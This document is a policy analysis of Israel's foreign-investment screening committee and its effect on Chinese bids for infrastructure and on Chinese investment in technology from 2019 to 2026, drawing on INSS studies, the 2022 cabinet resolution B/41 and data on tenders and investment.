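In their August 2020 INSS paper responding to the Comptroller, Lavi and Catarivas said he wanted regulators to be told that they "must consult" the committee before approving a potentially harmful investment. His recommendation was a little milder. He wanted regulators to consider whether to consult it in such cases, and to give reasons for their decision.

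Lavi and her co-authors wanted the committee to become a permanent body with real authority, "not merely an advisory agency". They also wanted the government to set criteria for the extent and form of foreign participation in infrastructure projects, and to publish them early in each tender. A company that could not win would then know before it spent money on a bid, and Israel would be less likely to offend the company's government by rejecting it at the end.

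Some of their concerns were economic. Foreign companies that win large public contracts have to buy Israeli products worth 20 to 35 percent of the contract's value. Chinese companies did not always reach that amount, and they often bought soil and building materials rather than the technology Israel hoped to sell. Lavi and Catarivas therefore wanted the government to encourage partnerships between foreign and Israeli companies.

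All of these remedies concern infrastructure. Publishing criteria in a tender would not affect private investment in a start-up, which involves no tender. Lavi and Efron had likewise criticized the gap in technology but made recommendations only about infrastructure. Lavi and Catarivas also left the government "a certain degree of flexibility" and did not say whether the new body should be able to block a deal, so a government could probably adopt much of their language and still approve any deal.

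### CFIUS and Ella's proposals

Ella had compared the committee with its foreign counterparts in an INSS paper published in November 2019, three weeks after the cabinet's decision. CFIUS operates under legislation and advises the president, while the Israeli committee has no basis in legislation and advises the regulator responsible for the sector. Countries with screening bodies often require investors to report certain deals. The Israeli cabinet had also not announced stricter treatment for investors controlled by foreign governments.

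Under a 2018 law, CFIUS can also review some minority investments in American companies with critical technology, if the investor gets a board seat or access to important technical information. It might therefore have been able to review the hypothetical 8 percent purchase if the start-up had been American.

Israel could strengthen its committee without copying all of this. Nahmias's *How can Israel mitigate the risk from Chinese investments?* reported that the American experts convened by FDD wanted Israel to review high-tech investments, though they admitted this would be unpopular there. They suggested limiting reviews to national security so that the process would not become cumbersome and deter investors.

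Ella came closest to saying which technologies Israel should cover. In 2019 he asked for a clear definition of sectors, including a category for new or uncertain fields that the government would reconsider from time to time. He also wanted officials to learn much more about China's economic plans and the Communist Party's ties to business. In February 2021 he suggested that Israel consider adding chips and certain parts of software, IT and life sciences to the committee's remit. Those sectors made up more than half of the technology deals in his database, although he did not want to cover all of software or life sciences.

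Reviewing Chinese deals alone would have been manageable. Ella counted about 12 a year in software and IT and between four and seven in chips. A rule for investors from every country would cover far more deals, many of them American. Adding sectors to the list would achieve little by itself, because the committee receives cases only from regulators that already approve investments. The government would first have to require foreign investors in chip companies to get a regulator's approval.

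## Did the committee change anything, and how does screening stand now?

Chinese companies won far fewer of the Israeli infrastructure tenders they bid for after the advisory committee started work in January 2020, and they stopped winning contracts to run infrastructure. Lavi, who reported this in a July 2022 study, attributes the change partly to the committee, although she and Efron had complained two years earlier that regulators could ignore it.

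The government kept no database of infrastructure tenders, so Lavi built one from parliamentary reports, the press, and the websites of state companies and Chinese contractors. She began with 72 tenders and kept 46 from 2001 to June 2022, each worth at least NIS 100 million. They covered ports, railways, light rail, power stations, desalination plants and roads. She left out tenders closed to foreigners. Official sources usually name only the winner, so she looked at the final stage of each tender. She counted a tender once even if several Chinese companies took part.

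Chinese companies bid in 28 of the 46 tenders and won 19, or 68 percent of those they entered. French companies, the next most active foreign bidders, bid in 28 percent of the tenders and won 46 percent of those. American companies bid in less than 10 percent. Lavi thinks Chinese companies won so often mainly because few other foreign companies were interested.

| Period | Tenders with a Chinese bid | Chinese wins |
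|---|---|---|
| 2001–2018 | 15 | 12 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 |
| January–June 2022 | 2 | 0 |

The first row is calculated from Lavi's totals. The rows add up to 16 wins in 19 tenders before 2020 (84 percent) and 3 in 9 afterwards (33 percent).

### Was it the committee?

Lavi's explanation is that even a voluntary committee can scare people because its discussions and messages get into the press. Regulators then hesitate to authorize a Chinese bid, Chinese companies wonder whether to enter, and possible partners worry that a Chinese company will hurt their chances. If she is right, the committee's lack of binding powers matters less than it seemed to in 2020, at least for projects that newspapers cover. But companies then have to guess what the government will accept, whereas Lavi had been asking for clear rules.

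Luck is unlikely to explain the later fall in the Chinese success rate, even though it is based on only nine tenders. If the nine Chinese losses had fallen at random among the 28 tenders, six or more would have landed in the last nine only about 1.3 percent of the time. The more serious problem is that some of the earlier wins were nearly automatic. SIPG was the only bidder for the Haifa terminal, and in many of the Tel Aviv light rail tenders every competing group included a Chinese company. The 84 percent therefore overstates how well Chinese companies did against real competition, and they may have won less often later partly because they had more rivals.

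Beijing's capital controls and the pandemic don't explain the drop very well. China restricted the movement of capital abroad in mid-2018, yet its companies won every Israeli tender they entered in 2019. Lavi thought it was too early to judge the effect of the pandemic, because tenders take so long to complete. Either cause should mainly have reduced the number of bids, but Chinese companies bid more often, entering nine tenders in two and a half years compared with 19 in the previous 19 years.

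That count also weakens Lavi's claim that the committee discouraged bidders, although some of the nine tenders may have opened before the committee existed. Her better evidence is that no Chinese company bid in the 2020 tender to privatize Haifa's older port or in the 2021 tender to operate the Tel Aviv metro.

American pressure is much harder to separate from the committee's influence. Lavi wrote that the pattern of wins "clearly reflects American influence over decision makers in Israel". Washington had been pressing Israel publicly since mid-2018 without stopping the Chinese wins of 2019, which suggests that pressure alone was not enough. But the pressure grew in 2020, when Pompeo visited in May and the United States blacklisted China Communications Construction Company in August for its work in the South China Sea. The company's subsidiary, Pan Mediterranean Engineering Company, was bidding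 for the Ramat Hovav power station and lost. A losing group in a later light rail tender claimed in court that American pressure had decided the result.

The cabinet had set up the committee partly because of American pressure, so the committee and the pressure probably worked together. The rules formally treat all foreign investors alike, but Iakimova (2024), in *Israel's Approach To Limitation Of Foreign Investments*, concluded that the committee had concentrated on deals with China and that Japanese and Indian investors faced no particular restrictions. India's Adani Group put $1.2 billion into the older Haifa port, according to Globes' *Foreign investment up 40% in 2023, thanks to one deal* (2024).

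None of this is evidence about technology deals. Lavi's mechanism works only if a regulator can refuse the deal and the press knows about it, and often neither is true of a private investment in a start-up.

### Building and running

Between the start of 2020 and June 2022, Chinese companies competed for five contracts to operate infrastructure and won none. The other four of their nine tenders must have been for construction, and they won three of those. Those three contracts were small, covering a bridge, another bridge with a light rail station, and early works around Rabin Square in Tel Aviv. Five of the six losses were for operating contracts, which Lavi considers more dangerous than construction. That pattern fits a security explanation better than a general loss of interest in Israel.

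In Lavi's account, a construction company works for a limited time, takes its fee from the government and leaves. It can't later shut the system down or make Israel depend on it, so the risk is low if the site is not sensitive. An operator manages the infrastructure for years and profits from it, which exposes Israel to both dangers. Operators also use local subcontractors, which she thinks reduces some of the risk, especially of espionage.

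A government can also let a foreign company into an operating project without giving it control. In 2019 PMEC and two Israeli companies, Mivtach Shamir and Rapac Energy, won the tender to buy the Alon Tavor power station. The National Security Council required that PMEC have no controlling interest and no veto over decisions. Lavi later put PMEC's stake at about 34 percent. These conditions are an example of what Lavi wanted from screening, but the tender ended before regulators could send the committee any cases, so Israeli officials already had ways to impose conditions without the committee when they wanted to.

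Lavi ended the study with three recommendations:

- The government should keep an up-to-date database of infrastructure tenders, so that the committee can see everything companies from one country are doing in Israel.
- It should set a maximum level of foreign involvement for each type of infrastructure, leaving construction fairly open and limiting operation. She cited the electricity reform, which kept the grid in state hands and capped how much power foreign companies could generate.
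- The committee should tell Israeli companies what the government requires of their foreign partnerships, so that they can adapt.

Lavi didn't want to drive Chinese companies out. Without them, only Israeli companies would be left to bid in some fields, and she expected higher costs and less experience as a result.

### What the cabinet changed in 2022

The security cabinet replaced the committee's rules on October 12, 2022, three months after Lavi's study appeared. The Israeli Government Secretariat published the new text as resolution B/41.

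Press accounts disagreed about whether the rule covered technology. The Jerusalem Post's *US wants ‘more action’ from Israel on China tech investments* reported that the committee would have to review all foreign investments in technology companies, but two Israeli officials correctly told Axios that the rule would not apply to private ones. A "foreign investment" still means a transaction that needs a regulator's approval, and the cabinet added no technology regulator to the list. A Shenzhen fund, for example, could still buy 8 percent of an Israeli computer-vision start-up without telling any official.

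In the resolution, the new thresholds help decide who counts as foreign, though Axios described them as the share of an Israeli company that a foreigner buys. Under the 2019 rules, a group controlled by Israelis counted as Israeli. Now a group also counts as foreign if a foreigner holds at least 20 percent of its means of control. If the committee suspects significant harm, a smaller "stakeholder" is enough. Axios and FDD's *Wary of China, Israel Toughens Screening of Foreign Investments* (2022) put that smaller stake at 5 percent. The group that bought Alon Tavor, in which PMEC held 34 percent, would presumably count as foreign under the new test even with Israelis in control.

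The biggest change concerns tenders. Each regulator had 60 days to consult the advisory committee about which subjects it would refer. For tenders in those subjects, the tender committee must now ask for the advisory committee's opinion during early screening, or as soon as possible if there is no such stage. FDD wrote that the new criteria would make referral mandatory, which is correct for these tenders. For everything else, the resolution leaves referral to the regulator's discretion, even in subjects on the list.

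Early referral addresses the warning by the State Comptroller of Israel (2020) that consultation might come too late. The Comptroller also complained that there was no stricter rule for bidders owned by foreign governments, and the cabinet's resolution does not add one.

The criticisms that Lavi and Efron made in 2020 fared as follows:

| Criticism in 2020 | Position under B/41 |
|---|---|
| No basis in legislation | Still a cabinet resolution, though the cabinet ordered draft amendments on regulators' powers |
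| Voluntary referral | Compulsory for tenders in listed subjects, voluntary otherwise |
| Non-binding advice | Unchanged |
| Staff with other duties | No dedicated staff, but more time: 45 days, or 30 for tenders, with a possible 15 more |
| Stakes short of control, and indirect investment through funds | Partly met by the 20 percent test, but only if the deal needs approval |
| No authority over technology | Unchanged |

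The unanimity rule remains, and silence still counts as approval. The committee can now ask for a referral whenever there may be grounds for concern about significant harm, rather than only in exceptional cases, but the regulator can still refuse.

In another change, similar to one Lavi and Ella requested in 2018, the committee may now consider the scope and character of a foreign investor's holdings in Israel as well as the proposed deal. It would need good data to do so, but the cabinet now requires the chief economist's department to give it a survey of foreign investment once a year, instead of every six months as in the Israeli Government Secretariat's 2019 text.

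The cabinet also told regulators to weigh national security as a public interest, but only where the law already allowed it. To remove that limit, it told the finance minister to publish draft legislation within 180 days, by about April 10, 2023.

Later in 2022 Jung Pak, a State Department official responsible for China policy, called Israel's screening "a good first step" but asked for more action, The Jerusalem Post reported. She mentioned Chinese investment in artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and robotics, fields that mostly remained outside the committee's reach.

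### A disqualification in Haifa Bay

In February 2024 the tender committee of the Israel Ports Company disqualified China Harbor Engineering Company, PMEC's parent, from a tender to build a port facility in Haifa Bay. The published reason was national security. That month, in INSS's *Involvement of Chinese companies in Israel’s infrastructure*, Lavi called the decision prudent because the facility or its location was sensitive. She wanted Israel to take a similar position toward companies from other foreign countries.

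This was a construction project, which Lavi generally considers lower-risk, but only when the site is not sensitive. The decision was also more open than the one in 2020, when officials cited a "lack of experience" in disqualifying PMEC from the Sorek 2 desalination tender. This time the security reason was published, which at least lets a company know why it lost.

The case looks like the early screening that B/41 requires. But it is weak evidence that the advisory committee had become stronger, because Lavi attributed the decision to security officials and did not mention the committee.

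Israelis were angry at the time about China's response to the war that began with the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Lavi warned against letting that anger damage Israel's future interests. She argued that Israel couldn't do without its ties to the world's second-largest economy and should steer them toward non-sensitive areas.

### Chinese money after 2020

Chinese investment in Israel then fell to almost nothing. Fadlon and Ben Tzur collected the annual totals from the Finance Ministry and the numbers of deals from IVC:

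| Year | Chinese investment | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.63 billion | 59 |
| 2021 | $470 million | 47 |
| 2022 | $343 million | 42 |
| 2023 | $39 million | 13 |
| 2024 | about $800 million | 19 |

The opening summary of their paper gives the 2023 figure as NIS 39 million, but the body gives it as $39 million, which is much more. The dollar figure must be right, because they put it at 0.12 percent of all foreign investment. Globes reported that total as $32.9 billion for the year, and 0.12 percent of it is about $39 million.

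The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one deal. Playtika, the Chinese-owned games company, bought another Israeli games company, SuperPlay, for about $700 million. Without that deal, the total would have been around $100 million.

Fadlon and Ben Tzur blame the decline on American pressure, the screening committee, a more selective investment policy in Beijing, the pandemic and the war. They describe the committee as a significant barrier in regulated sectors, but the deal counts offer little evidence that it contributed to the decline elsewhere. The number of deals fell from 76 in 2018 to 40 in 2019, before the committee started work, and then rose to 59 in its first year. The steepest later drop came in 2023.

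A general slump explains part of that drop. According to Finance Ministry figures, foreign investors of all nationalities made 1,563 deals in Israel in 2023, down 38 percent from 2,502 the year before. The number of Chinese deals in IVC's data fell by 69 percent, so something more specific to China probably also contributed. The war may have played a part, but it began in October and cannot explain any decline in the first nine months of the year.

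Chinese state-owned companies and funds have almost disappeared as direct investors since 2023, leaving mostly venture funds and private investors. Fadlon and Ben Tzur found that the remaining money goes mainly into minority stakes in fields that seem less sensitive, such as financial technology and life sciences. Life sciences accounted for about 40 percent of deals between 2020 and 2025, and software and IT for another 31 percent.

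Fadlon and Ben Tzur read this as an effort to avoid scrutiny. They may be right, but life sciences was already the largest sector in Ella's earlier database, so investors did not have to change direction much. The field isn't clearly harmless. Fadlon and Ben Tzur regard parts of life sciences as low-risk, but they note that the United States now reviews foreign investments in biotechnology because of its possible military uses.

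Chinese contractors have done better than Chinese investors. In 2025 they signed agreements worth about NIS 7 billion to build power plants for Dalia Energy. This is close to what Lavi recommended for power stations, which was to let foreigners build them while Israelis keep control, but the contracts are far larger than the construction tenders Chinese companies won in 2020 and 2021. Chinese attempts to join light rail projects ran into obstacles, which Fadlon and Ben Tzur think were probably due to unannounced security screening.

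While Chinese investment in Israel shrank, goods trade between the two countries reached a record $21.7 billion in 2025, mostly because Israel imported more. Mordechai Chaziza described the same pattern in the newspaper Maariv on December 4, 2026, and asked whether Israel was becoming too dependent on Beijing. A committee that reviews investments has no say over imported equipment, even if the supplier could interrupt deliveries or use the equipment to collect data. Fadlon and Ben Tzur therefore want cybersecurity checks on suppliers and better control of supply chains alongside investment screening.

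They also want Israel to define which sectors are open to Chinese money, as Lavi has since 2018. But they want Israel to do this in coordination with the United States, while Lavi and Efron wanted it to first set its limits on its own.

### The rules in 2026

Israel still has no general law or approval system for foreign investment. Platt, Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate M and A 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describe rules for particular sectors, mostly utilities and infrastructure. Regulators can add conditions on foreign ownership to licenses, and the government can include such conditions in tenders and contracts.

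Platt and colleagues also write that the committee can review transactions that fall outside the rules on foreign investment. That may be true of a deal that needs a regulator's approval for some other reason, but the claim is hard to reconcile with B/41 if it covers an ordinary purchase of start-up shares.

The committee published a general methodology and guidelines in August 2024. It has not disclosed which deals it reviewed or what it recommended, so outsiders can't tell how often regulators ask for its advice or reject it.
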